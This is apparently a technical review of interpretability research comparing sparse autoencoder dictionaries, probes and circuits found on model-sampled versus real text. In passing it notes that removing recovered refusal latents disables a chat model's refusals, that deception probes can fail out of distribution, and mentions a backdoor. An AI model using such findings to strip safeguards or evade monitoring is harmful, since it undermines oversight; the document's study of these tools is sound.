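Good reconstruction on real text doesn't show that a dictionary fitted to the model's own text has the same features as one fitted to real text, because two dictionaries can rebuild the same activations from different parts. Similarly, one person could describe any location on a map exactly by its distance north and east, and another by its distance northeast and northwest, although they have no directions in common.

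Cho and colleagues have published their trained dictionaries, so someone could probably make the comparison for GPT-2, Gemma and Llama without training new ones. As with circuits, though, the result would mean little unless we also knew how many latents two dictionaries share when both are fitted to the same real text.

### How much the seed changes

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained TopK autoencoders on the same text in the same order and changed only the seed. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents had a match across seeds. In a dictionary of about 33,000 latents for Pythia 160M, 42% did.

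Paulo and Belrose used a stricter test than the shared feature ratio. Cho and colleagues compared only the decoders, which hold the latents' directions. Paulo and Belrose also matched the encoders, which determine when each latent is active. They counted a latent as shared only if both matchings paired it with the same latent in the other dictionary, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. The percentages in the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

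Training more dictionaries recovers some of the missing latents, but slowly. When Paulo and Belrose compared one Pythia dictionary with eight others, about 35% of its latents had no match in any of them. An unmatched latent is not necessarily a mistake. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given only this description could predict fairly well which passages would activate it. The most similar latent in the other dictionary, with a similarity of 0.10, responded to single characters and fragments inside longer words.

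A latent that appears in a dictionary fitted to self-sampled text but not in one fitted to the Pile may be an artefact of the model's own text, or it may be a real feature that the Pile dictionary missed. Even when two dictionaries are fitted to identical text, one can miss a feature that the other finds. Rarely active latents are especially likely to go unmatched, so analysts should compare latents that are active about equally often.

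Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries overlap less when they are larger or have more latents active at once, and overlap more when they are trained longer. An older design, which uses a penalty to keep most latents at zero, is more stable than TopK. They attribute the differences between seeds to the training problem itself, which has many good solutions, and the one that training reaches can depend on where it starts. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but shouldn't be read as a complete list of the features the model uses.

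### How much the amount of text changes

The length of training matters so much that it could easily be mistaken for an effect of the text's source. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries on activations from 5, 25 and 50 million tokens of FineWeb and matched each with a reference dictionary that had used 500 million. They used the same strict test as Paulo and Belrose. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that picks the largest values across a batch of tokens instead of for each token, and ReLU is the older design with a penalty:

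| Model and design | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B, ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3 8B, BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Pythia 160M, BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |

Reconstruction improves much sooner than latent overlap. Ghosh and colleagues measured it on a scale where 1 means the reconstruction does not harm the model's predictions and 0 means it harms them as much as setting the activations to zero. For Gemma with BatchTopK, the dictionaries trained on 5 million tokens scored on average only 0.007 below the reference. Two dictionaries can therefore reconstruct activations almost equally well while sharing hardly any latents by the strict test. This is the main reason to interpret the reconstruction scores for self-sampled text cautiously.

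The small dictionaries were partly related to the reference. At 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder matchings agreed on a partner for 67% of Gemma's BatchTopK latents, but most of those partners weren't similar enough to count as shared. A looser threshold would have counted some mismatched pairs as shared. In one Gemma pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the latent in the small dictionary responded to words about medicine, particularly cancer, while its partner in the reference responded to mathematical expressions and code. In a pair above 0.8, both latents responded to comparatives, such as those followed by "than".

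These percentages compare amounts of text and don't measure the effect of the seed. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched latents have the same position number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the dictionaries started from the same random weights. If they did, a new seed would probably have lowered the percentages further.

Cho and colleagues used 100 million tokens for most of their dictionaries, twice the largest of these budgets but a fifth of the reference. The number of shared latents was still rising steeply at 50 million tokens, so their dictionaries may not have settled. For example, they found an overlap of about 10% between seeds for Llama 3.1 8B in dictionaries of 16,384 latents, while Paulo and Belrose found 30% for Llama 3 8B with eight times as many latents and a stricter test. The larger dictionaries should have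 overlapped less. Different amounts of training could explain this, although the two groups also fitted their dictionaries to different parts of the model.

### What a fair match would need

To isolate the effect of the text's source, an analyst could fit two dictionaries to real text and two to self-sampled text, using four different seeds but the same size, settings and number of tokens. Suppose the two from real text share 30% of their latents and the two from self-sampled text share 28%. If a dictionary from real text and one from self-sampled text also share about 29%, changing both the source and the seed made no more difference than changing the seed alone. If they share only 10%, the source affects which latents the dictionary learns.

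Low overlap between seeds limits what such a test can detect. In Llama 3.2 3B, the shared feature ratio was 0.18 for the model's own text and 0.22 for the Pile, so about four in five latents would go unmatched even if the two kinds of text were interchangeable. Pythia 1.4B would be a much better choice, because 71% of the latents from its own text reappeared with a different seed and its training data is public.

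Even if two latents match closely in direction, the analyst has to run the dictionary on real inputs to check whether the latent is active on them. A dictionary fitted to the model's text may also have no latent for a subject the model seldom writes about.

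## Features that sampled text leaves out

Suppose a feature is active on one token in ten million of the real data. In 100 million real tokens, an analyst can expect to see it about 10 times. If the model writes about that subject a hundredth as often, the expected count in 100 million self-sampled tokens is 0.1, and the chance of seeing the feature even once is

$$1 - e^{-0.1} \approx 0.095$$

or about 9.5%. The analyst would need 3 billion tokens for a 95% chance of seeing it once, and 10 billion to expect 10 occurrences again, far more than Cho and colleagues sampled from any model.

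This calculation treats every token as an independent draw, but tokens about the same subject tend to occur together in the same text. If the feature is active on ten tokens in every text that contains it, 100 million real tokens will contain one such text on average, with a 37% chance of containing none. The chance that the self-sampled tokens contain any such text is about 1%.

A hundredfold shortfall is an assumption, but similar shortfalls do occur. The topic of the Harry Potter backdoor, for example, was about a fiftieth as common in the model's samples as in its fine-tuning data. Sampling can also overrepresent content, as it did with memorised triggers.

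A sparse autoencoder may not learn a latent for a feature that appears only a few times in its training data. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes a failed search for a latent that detects purple underparts in photographs of birds. None of the four images retrieved for the best match showed the colour, which the paper attributes to too few photographs containing it. By one rule of thumb for language models, a dictionary needs about a billion active latents to include a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

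If that rule holds at smaller sizes, a dictionary of 16,000 latents can isolate concepts that appear about once in 16,000 tokens. It would miss the one-in-ten-million feature even if it were trained on real data. The shortfall matters more for a feature that is active on one real token in 5,000, which should get a latent from real text. If the feature were a hundredth as frequent in self-sampled text, it would still appear 200 times in 100 million tokens but would probably be too rare to get a latent.

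### How the sampling rule changes the count

The analyst can adjust how often the model makes unlikely choices. The usual setting is the *temperature* $T$, which changes each token's probability $p_i$ to

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the earlier example, with token probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, a temperature of 2 raises the last probability to about 0.12, and a temperature of 0.5 lowers it to about 0.007.

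These effects multiply. If a text reaches some subject only after three choices that each have probability 0.05, plain sampling reaches it once in 8,000 texts. The rate is about once in 600 at the temperature-2 probability and about once in 3 million at the temperature-0.5 probability. Top-p sampling at p = 0.9 never reaches it. Once a text is about heraldry, however, heraldic words are likely, so truncation excludes them mainly in the first few words.

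A higher temperature also flattens the probabilities in the middle of a sentence, which makes the text less coherent and less like anything the model would normally write. This weakens the reason for using the model's own text. Raising the temperature for only the first few tokens would avoid much of this problem.

Cho and colleagues measured how much of each model's vocabulary appeared in its samples, both anywhere in the text and as the opening token:

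| Model | Vocabulary | Appears anywhere | Appears as the opening token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 50,257 | 99.80% | 21.49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,000 | 98.04% | 10.31% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 50,254 | 99.31% | 5.43% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 50,254 | 99.04% | 3.14% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 256,000 | 93.44% | 0.40% |

Gemma's samples begin with only about 1,000 different tokens, but the figures for tokens anywhere in the text are high. Cho and colleagues take these high figures as a sign that the samples adequately cover the model's distribution. But a feature depends on context as well as the token. For example, the word "shell" may appear thousands of times in sampled texts about beaches but never in one about computer commands.

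They suggest that a narrow range of openings may have made their dictionaries less stable, but Gemma has by far the narrowest range and its own text worked about as well as the Pile. A narrow range isn't necessarily a defect either, because many tokens are word fragments that would rarely begin a real text.

The number of separate texts may also matter, because each text has only one opening. A sample of 100 million tokens contains about 780,000 texts of 128 tokens or about 98,000 texts of 1,024 tokens. Cho and colleagues trained their autoencoders on sequences of 128 tokens for GPT-2 and 1,024 for Gemma. If the sampled texts had those lengths, GPT-2's samples had about eight times as many openings per token as Gemma's, each a chance to start on a new subject.

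They propose raising the temperature or choosing the opening token uniformly at random, but tested neither. With uniform sampling, the opening tokens of 98,000 texts would cover roughly a third of Gemma's vocabulary. However, many texts would begin with a word fragment or a stray symbol, and the model might continue those in ways that bear little resemblance to real text.

### A transfer test between two corpora

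In 2024, researchers measured how much a sparse autoencoder's dictionary depends on its training text. They trained two sparse autoencoders on the same layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model, using the Pile for one and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots, for the other. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on 400 million tokens with identical settings. The researchers also put the Pile's texts into the model's chat format, so formatting alone should not explain the differences.

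They then scored each dictionary on both corpora:

| Fitted to | Scored on | Explained variance | Increase in the model's loss | Active latents per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 81.2% | 0.390 | 57 |
| The Pile | Chat | 75.4% | 0.502 | 75 |
| Chat | The Pile | 74.2% | 0.616 | 71 |
| The Pile | The Pile | 80.8% | 0.280 | 63 |

Each dictionary did better on the kind of text it was trained on. On the other kind, it used more latents and still reconstructed the activations less accurately. Each corpus had only one dictionary, so the effect of the seed is unknown, but a lucky seed would not explain why each dictionary did better on a different corpus.

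The researchers found a much larger difference than this seemingly tolerable loss of about six percentage points when they tested a single concept, the model's *refusal direction*. This is the average activation on harmful instructions minus the average on harmless ones, measured at the last token before the reply. They rebuilt it from the most relevant latents in each dictionary, and needed more than 32 latents from the Pile dictionary to do better than a single latent from the chat dictionary.

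The latents suggest why. The chat dictionary's two most important latents were active at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The Pile dictionary's most important latent was active mostly at the end of a chatbot's reply, and its second on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The Pile latent closest to the refusal direction seemed to represent harm in general and was active on words such as "terrorists". The researchers argue that the Pile contains plenty of text about harm but few harmful requests, so a latent for such requests would do little to reduce the training error.

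Average scores are unlikely to reveal a gap like this. Suppose a dictionary explains 80% of the variance on most tokens but none on the one token in a thousand that determines whether the network refuses. If the variance is similar on all tokens, the average is 79.92%. An analyst would take the 0.08-point difference for noise, even though the dictionary is missing the feature that matters most for a safety audit.

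Neither corpus consisted of this model's own text. People wrote most of the Pile, and various models wrote the replies in the chat data. The result therefore concerns the text's subject matter rather than its source. It is still relevant to self-sampled text, because a chat model that writes its own prompts may produce few harmful ones. A dictionary trained only on the users' messages, about 100 million tokens, also reconstructed the direction better than the Pile dictionary did.

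### From base models to chat models

Dictionaries can also work well on models they were not fitted to. In earlier work, dictionaries fitted to the base versions of Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, before fine-tuning for chat, reconstructed the chat versions' activations almost as well as dictionaries fitted to the chat versions. The base dictionaries failed on fewer than 1% of activations, mostly at the start token and other positions where activations are unusually large. The transfer failed altogether for the first Gemma 2B, whose chat version had weights unusually different from the base version's.

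Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, repeated the test on six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They fitted dictionaries of 65,536 latents to base models running on general text. Switching the text to chat data increased the unexplained variance by about 5%, and then switching to the chat model added another 2–3%, so the change of text had the larger effect.

The 2024 Qwen experiment led to the same conclusion for refusal. A dictionary fitted to the base model on chat data reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than one fitted to the chat model on the Pile. When fitting a dictionary, an analyst may therefore gain more from using the right text than from using the exact model under study.

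The simplest explanation for the transfer is that fine-tuning hardly changes the activations. Galichin and colleagues think this is incomplete. They ran base and chat models on identical text and selected the tokens where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which were about 13–17% of the total. On these tokens, they compared two errors:

$$\text{ER} = \frac{\text{error of the dictionary's reconstruction of } x_{\text{chat}}}{\text{error of using } x_{\text{base}} \text{ in place of } x_{\text{chat}}}$$

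The ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the base dictionary captured much of what fine-tuning had changed. It did so with different latents, as only 10–50% of the latents active in either model were active in both.

In the *feature drift* account, fine-tuning changes when existing features are active instead of creating new ones. This is plausible, but would be stronger with a baseline for the overlap. Any two activations with a similarity below 0.9 will tend to use different latents, and a large dictionary can often reconstruct an unfamiliar activation from latents that have no clear relation to it.

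Drift would help someone fitting a dictionary to imperfect text, since a latent learned in one context could still be useful in another, but only if the dictionary contains that latent. In Gemma 2 2B, Galichin and colleagues tried to rebuild the chat model's refusal direction from the 64 base-dictionary latents whose activity in the chat model differed most between harmful and harmless requests. The result had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the true direction. Even when scaled optimally, it leaves $1 - 0.51^2 \approx 74\%$ of the direction's squared length unexplained.

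The base dictionary's latents missed much of the refusal direction, but removing the part they did recover disabled the chat model's refusals about as effectively as removing the true direction from its activations. The dictionary therefore contained latents involved in refusal, but spread the concept over dozens of them. Galichin and colleagues didn't report the same reconstruction with a chat-trained dictionary, so it's unclear how much of the shortfall comes from the dictionary's training text.

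### Labels that depend on the corpus

A feature that appears in the samples can still get the wrong label if the samples show only some of the contexts where it is active. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this when they looked at which sentences most activated neurons in BERT, an early language model, using four collections of text with 624,712 sentences in total.

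Neuron 221 in the last layer seemed to have a clear meaning in each collection. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated it most were about what a song meant. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and described historical events. In novels, they described a character taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron among the neurons they checked. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences that most activated a neuron, and in only 14% of sets of randomly chosen sentences. But they also found one in 82% of the sets that most activated a random direction in BERT's activations. A clear pattern in the top examples for a direction is therefore poor evidence that the network uses that direction to represent anything specific.

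Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the geometry of the activations. Sentences from the four collections occupy different regions, and sentences close together tend to resemble one another. The highest-scoring sentences in any direction often come from one small neighbourhood, so they share a subject whether or not the direction represents it. In another collection, the highest-scoring sentences come from a different neighbourhood. Bolukbasi and colleagues also attribute the illusion to people seeing patterns where there are none.

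Some directions did have a more stable meaning. Within a single collection, between 23% and 30% of the tested pairs of neurons and words showed a steady trend, with the word becoming more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. The trend held in all four collections for 1.9% of pairs. That is far more than chance would produce, but it means most trends seen in one collection were absent or different in another.

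Sparse autoencoders are meant to give each latent a single meaning, but their latents can change meaning too. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) examined a dictionary fitted to GPT-2 small on OpenWebText, in which one latent responds to islands and beaches in web text and to nested indentation in code. An analyst whose samples contained no code would have no reason to doubt the label "islands and beaches".

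Dorrell also derived a sign that a dictionary doesn't fit the text it is being used on, which is that one latent is active only when another is. If training has gone well, this shouldn't happen. Suppose a dictionary has separate latents for "dog" and "labrador", with directions at right angles and a length of 1. A labrador that activates both at strength 1 incurs a penalty of 2 under the usual sparsity penalty. A single latent pointing between them would incur a penalty of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Since "labrador" is never active without "dog", training can replace it with the combined latent and lose nothing.

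Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of latents on OpenWebText and found none that broke the rule. None broke it on English Wikipedia either, but some did on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. For example, a latent for French loan words, which is rarely active in English, was active across much of French Wikipedia, including whenever a latent for words like "as" was active.

If a dictionary violates Dorrell's conditions on some text, that is a good sign that the text differs from the dictionary's training data. Satisfying the conditions is weaker evidence of a good fit, because they are necessary but not sufficient. For example, a dictionary could satisfy them on English conversations and still have no latent for refusal.

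### Probes trained on synthetic text

*Probes*, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, avoid part of the coverage problem because the person who trains one chooses the concept and supplies examples of it. However, those examples may still not resemble real ones.

In one case, probes trained on synthetic data apparently did work on real data. The abstract that the ICML conference lists under *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* describes probes for "high-stakes" conversations, meaning ones that could lead to significant harm. The probes reached an average AUROC above 0.91 on varied real-world data, about as good as medium-sized language models set up for the same task.

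Deception has proved harder. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* reports that deception probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct may fail on datasets they weren't trained on. Performance recovered when the probes used only a few *principal components*, the directions along which the training activations vary most. With the right components, they did nearly as well as probes trained on the new data. The training text evidently contained the relevant signal, but the original probes also relied on directions that were informative only in that text.

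Sampled text can leave out features because of its length as well as its subject. Researchers found that misuse-detection probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. A dictionary fitted to samples of a few hundred tokens may have a similar weakness if users send whole reports, since some features might appear only after many pages.

### Ways to widen coverage

An analyst who knows how people use the model can prompt it to write about those subjects. Suppose 1% of the 100 million tokens come from prompts about heraldry, and the missing feature is active on one token in 1,000 of that text. The feature will then appear about 1,000 times instead of 0.1 times, but its rate in the whole mixture will still be only one in 100,000. By the rule of thumb above, heraldry would have to make up about 6% of the text for a dictionary of 16,000 latents to learn the feature.

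Only a few subjects fit at 6% each, and the method doesn't help with subjects that aren't on the list. Prompted samples also don't show how often the model would write about something unprompted, so the analyst shouldn't use them to estimate how common a feature is.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports that a dictionary of 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet contained few specific to biological weapons. The most relevant ones concerned dangerous or illegal items more broadly. After the researchers added synthetic text about biological weapons to the ordinary training mixture, the dictionary had latents for much more specific parts of the subject.

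Anthropic presents this as preliminary work and gives no count of the new latents. Latents learned from synthetic text could also respond to how that text is written, so they need testing on real examples. The result still suggests that the original dictionary lacked these latents because of the training mixture, since the model's activations contained enough information for them.

Public text can fill gaps the analyst didn't think of, because people write about things the model seldom brings up. It also includes subjects the model may never have learned. In the Qwen experiment, 400 million tokens of the Pile did not produce a good refusal latent, so size alone is not a good reason to choose a public dataset. A smaller collection that resembles real use would probably have been a better addition.

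When only a few million tokens on a subject are available, the analyst can start from a general dictionary. Researchers compared three ways to do this on Gemma 2B, using between 1 and 10 million tokens of textbooks per subject. Fine-tuning the general dictionary and training a small new one both gave good reconstructions. But the fine-tuned latents were almost identical to the original ones, so the better reconstruction didn't come from new concepts.

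The third way was to train a small dictionary on the general dictionary's errors on the textbooks. Its reconstructions were slightly worse, but its latents were rarer in web text and less similar to the existing ones. In a blind comparison of 100 latents from each of the two small dictionaries, the raters judged this dictionary's latents more specific to the subject. This method is probably the better choice for an analyst looking for missing features.

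Another option is to generate extra text and keep the most varied part. Ghosh and colleagues compared random selection with a method that repeatedly picks the activation farthest from those already chosen. Latents from the varied selection were easier for a language model to describe in 79% of comparisons, but reconstruction was usually worse. The method also favoured large activations, and in Gemma 2 2B their average size rose by 29% when it kept 1% of the data. Ghosh and colleagues did not test whether the extra variety included rare subjects, and selection can't supply a subject that the samples lack.

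A wider dictionary helps capture a feature only if the feature appears in the text often enough for the dictionary to learn it. Even then, some of the extra latents will split common concepts into narrower ones. Dorrell proves that, for an idealised dictionary with unlimited width, one optimal solution gives every data point its own latent. Anthropic estimates that covering every feature in a layer might take more computing power than is currently available for pre-training.

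A wider dictionary can also score better without having learned anything. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, the scores for matching latents to labelled concepts rose steadily as an untrained dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 latents. The best match for any concept improves by chance when there are more random directions to choose from. An analyst who widens a dictionary to find a rare feature should therefore compare the result with that of an untrained dictionary of the same size.

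## Circuits found on one set of inputs and run on another

A sparse dictionary lists features, but it doesn't show which parts of the network turn them into an answer. Circuit discovery is the search for those parts, and its results depend in several ways on which inputs the analyst chooses.

### Pruning a network on one prompt

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automates the search for circuits with an algorithm called ACDC, which treats a language model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Each *edge* carries one node's output to another.

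Given the prompt "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", GPT-2 small continues with 18 or a higher number. ACDC also needs a corrupted prompt that lacks this constraint, such as "The war lasted from 1501 to 15". It runs the model on the corrupted prompt and stores the activations. Then it works backwards from the output, testing one edge at a time by replacing the signal on that edge with the stored one. If $G$ is the full model and $H$ is what remains of the circuit, ACDC permanently removes edge $e$ when

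$$D(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

Here $D$ is the KL divergence between the two outputs, averaged over all prompts, and $\tau$ is a threshold the analyst sets. On this task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

The search removes any edge that has no effect on the prompts, so the prompts limit what it can find. The corrupted prompts matter just as much, because patching can't detect what both prompts share, as with the prompts about France and Italy. Both prompts above contain the century "15", so ACDC removes an edge that carries only the century, even if the model's output depends on it. Conmy and colleagues found that discovery methods are very sensitive to the choice of corrupted prompts.

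Pruning edges by their average effect can remove edges that matter on only a few prompts. Suppose removing an edge raises the divergence by 0.5 on one prompt in 100 and has no effect on the rest. The average rises by 0.005, so pruning with a threshold of 0.01 removes the edge. The same threshold keeps an edge whose removal raises the divergence by 0.02 on every prompt.

The result can also depend on the order in which edges are tested. If edges A and B carry the same information, removing A does little harm while B is still there, but B then becomes essential. If B were tested first, A would be kept instead. The circuits found on two sets of inputs can therefore differ even if the model does the same thing on both.

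### Circuits that differ but still transfer

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports that GPT-2 small's circuits for subject–verb agreement fell into two groups, depending on the sentence template. Circuits in the same group shared many edges, but circuits in different groups shared almost none. The paper concludes that the model uses different circuits for different templates, but low overlap doesn't establish that without testing each group's circuits on the other group's templates.

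A circuit may not be faithful even on the input used to find it. *Query Circuits* (2025) gives an example in which a gradient-based method failed to find a faithful circuit for one prompt, but circuits found on paraphrases of that prompt worked on the original prompt.

Bayat Makou and colleagues ran the most thorough transfer test so far. Each prompt has five unrelated words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again, so the model should continue with the target. For the corrupted prompts, they replaced the repeated five words with random ones.

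They sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the Pile, the models' training data, and drew all the words in a prompt from the same band. A control condition mixed the bands in proportion to natural frequency. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models, with three fresh draws of words for each condition, which produced 75 circuits.

The table compares the circuits' structure and accuracy. Overlap is again shared edges as a fraction of all the edges in either circuit:

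| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

In Pythia 1.4B, two circuits from different bands share just over a third of their edges, and two from the same band share only slightly more. Most of the structural difference therefore comes from repeating the extraction. Accuracy falls by only one to three percentage points when the condition changes.

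The circuits also draw on a common set of edges. In the four models above 70M parameters, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions retained at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. The edges found in all five conditions retained only 14% to 71% across the five models. This would be expected if ACDC often selects one of several edges that would each work.

In Pythia 1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on common words, but circuits from the two more common bands scored only 71.7% on rare words, a gap that doesn't show in averages over all conditions. The rare-word circuits were also larger, so they may have included parts that the common-word circuits lacked. The weaker transfer from common to rare words is a concern for self-sampled text, which may lack rare material. On a second task, subject–verb agreement, the asymmetry reversed in four of the five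 models, so it isn't a general rule. Transfer on that task was otherwise about as good as on copying.

### How small a difference the test could detect

The smallest accuracy advantage on a circuit's own band that the copying test had an 80% chance of detecting was 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. Bayat Makou and colleagues found an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. They attribute it to substituting activations from corrupted prompts, because it nearly disappeared when they substituted zeros instead.

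That explanation is uncertain. With zeros, the circuits in the larger models barely worked, which left little room for any difference. With average activations, the advantage in the three largest models rose from 0.016–0.028 to 0.048–0.069. These differences weren't statistically significant, but they aren't evidence that the effect had gone away, so a small amount of real specialisation remains possible.

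The positive control shows that the procedure can detect a large difference. It used ten small networks trained to either copy from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue token at the start of each prompt. Seven learned both rules. In six of those seven, disabling attention heads damaged only the copying, and disabling feed-forward layers damaged only the memorised answers.

The discovery procedure found the difference in all six. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.211, and adding the edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other. But this is an easy case, because the two rules rely on entirely different kinds of components.

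They also swapped activations between prompts from different bands. In the models above 70M, the output followed the swapped-in activations at least 94% of the time, whether or not the bands matched. This is weaker evidence about how the models find the answer, because the swaps worked best in late layers, where the answer may already be present.

The study gives a good reason not to treat low overlap between circuits found on synthesised and real inputs as a failure. It is weaker evidence that circuits found on synthesised inputs would work on real ones, because its copying prompts all had the same layout and differed only in their words. Self-sampled text could differ from real text in many other ways.

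### Keeping components or keeping connections

A transfer score also depends on which edges the analyst keeps when running a circuit in isolation. Suppose a circuit contains the edge from head A to head B, but not the edges from A to C and D. *Edge-level* scoring keeps only the edge from A to B. *Node-level* scoring, which Bayat Makou and colleagues call source-level, keeps all of A's outgoing edges.

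In Pythia 1.4B, the core of edges found in all five conditions scored about 12% accuracy at edge level and 85 points higher at node level. Nearly all of the apparent success at node level came from connections outside the core. An analyst who used node-level scoring to test a circuit found on synthesised inputs could therefore credit it with parts of the real mechanism that it had missed.

The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, which predicts "Mary" as the recipient when John gives something away, shows how much a few missing edges can matter. Its discoverers described a procedure that finds the names, discards any that occur twice and returns the remaining one. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) adds "Mary was happy" to the middle of the prompt, so that both names occur twice. In another version,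 Mary's name occurs three times.

The described procedure should fail on these prompts. But the circuit still favoured the right answer, and did so more strongly than the full model. The scores are the average difference between the logits for the right and wrong names:

| Prompt | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit found on the altered prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | – |
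| Mary twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.621 |
| Mary three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 0.974 |

Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's success to the way they tested it. The original circuit includes connections that detect when John's name repeats, but none that do this for Mary's, because Mary's name didn't repeat in the prompts used for discovery. Running the circuit alone leaves out the connections that detect Mary's repetition, so it detects only John's and always steers away from John. The full model detects both repetitions and is less certain. Counting only correct answers would have suggested that the circuit transferred extremely well, even though it produced those answers differently from the full model.

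When Nainani and colleagues searched for circuits on the altered prompts, they found the same 26 nodes and all 110 of the original edges. The circuit gained 10 edges when the prompt mentioned Mary twice and 20 when it mentioned her three times, so the original edges made up 92% and 85% of the new circuits. Starting the search from the original circuit favours a high overlap, but the researchers also measured the effects of the model's other heads and found none that they needed to add.

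### Transfer that fails

Circuits for copying may transfer unusually well. When Rai and colleagues compared circuits from different versions of a task, all nine pairs for copying a repeated sequence transferred in both directions, but only 3 of the 21 pairs for the indirect-object task did.

Small changes to a prompt sometimes made a circuit fail. In the task about which object is in which box, a Qwen2.5-7B circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth object, where a score of 1 matches the full model. The model may process early and late items differently, in which case a better discovery method wouldn't make the circuit transfer. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) reports that how consistently a model uses one circuit across subtasks can predict how well the model generalises.

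A circuit can also fail on ordinary examples of the task it came from. As well as the indirect-object circuit, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tested the greater-than circuit and a circuit that names the next undescribed parameter in a Python function's documentation, or docstring. They computed the KL divergence between circuit and model for a million pairs of clean and corrupted prompts. In one test, they combined the prompts freely. In the other, they followed the original studies, in which the two prompts differ only in the details that matter for the task:

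| Circuit | Mean, free pairing | Maximum, free pairing | Mean, original pairing | Maximum, original pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

The original pairing gives much lower averages, but two of the circuits still fail badly on some prompts. In one, Stephen and Jacob had fun at the house, and Jacob gave someone a necklace. The model answers "Stephen", but the circuit answers "Jacob". With free pairing, seven of the docstring circuit's ten worst cases involved the same corrupted prompt, which has a parameter named "file". The circuit often answered "file" even though that name wasn't in the clean prompt, so connections outside the circuit must affect the answer.

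The greater-than circuit held up much better. Even in its ten worst cases with free pairing, its most likely answer matched the model's. Its largest errors came from pairing years such as 1694, which leave few valid endings, with corrupted years that allow almost any.

These failures happened even though the kind of input didn't change, so the baseline from real inputs matters for worst cases as well as averages.

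uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also calculated how many examples such a test needs. With 1,282 independent examples, the error at the 96th percentile of the sample is an upper bound on the true 95th percentile with 95% confidence. That bound covers only the distribution that the examples came from, so a million self-sampled prompts would not provide a bound for real ones.

Mathematical proof can replace sampling in some networks with continuous inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a search for circuits whose outputs provably stay close to the network's throughout a region around the given inputs. These circuits were about as small as those checked by sampling, and much more robust. But the guarantee holds only within that region, and a photograph may be far outside the region around an optimised image.

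### Mechanisms tested on natural text

Some mechanisms found on artificial prompts have passed tests on text that people wrote. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that make Pythia 1B write "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". They searched using 400 such pairs and reduced the main pathway to 18 neurons and one attention head. They report that this pathway also works for other sentence structures and for sentences from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

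The tests measured whether swapping the circuit's activations between the singular and plural sentences changes the verb, and whether replacing them with averages removes the preference. They show that the circuit controls agreement, but none of them runs the circuit alone.

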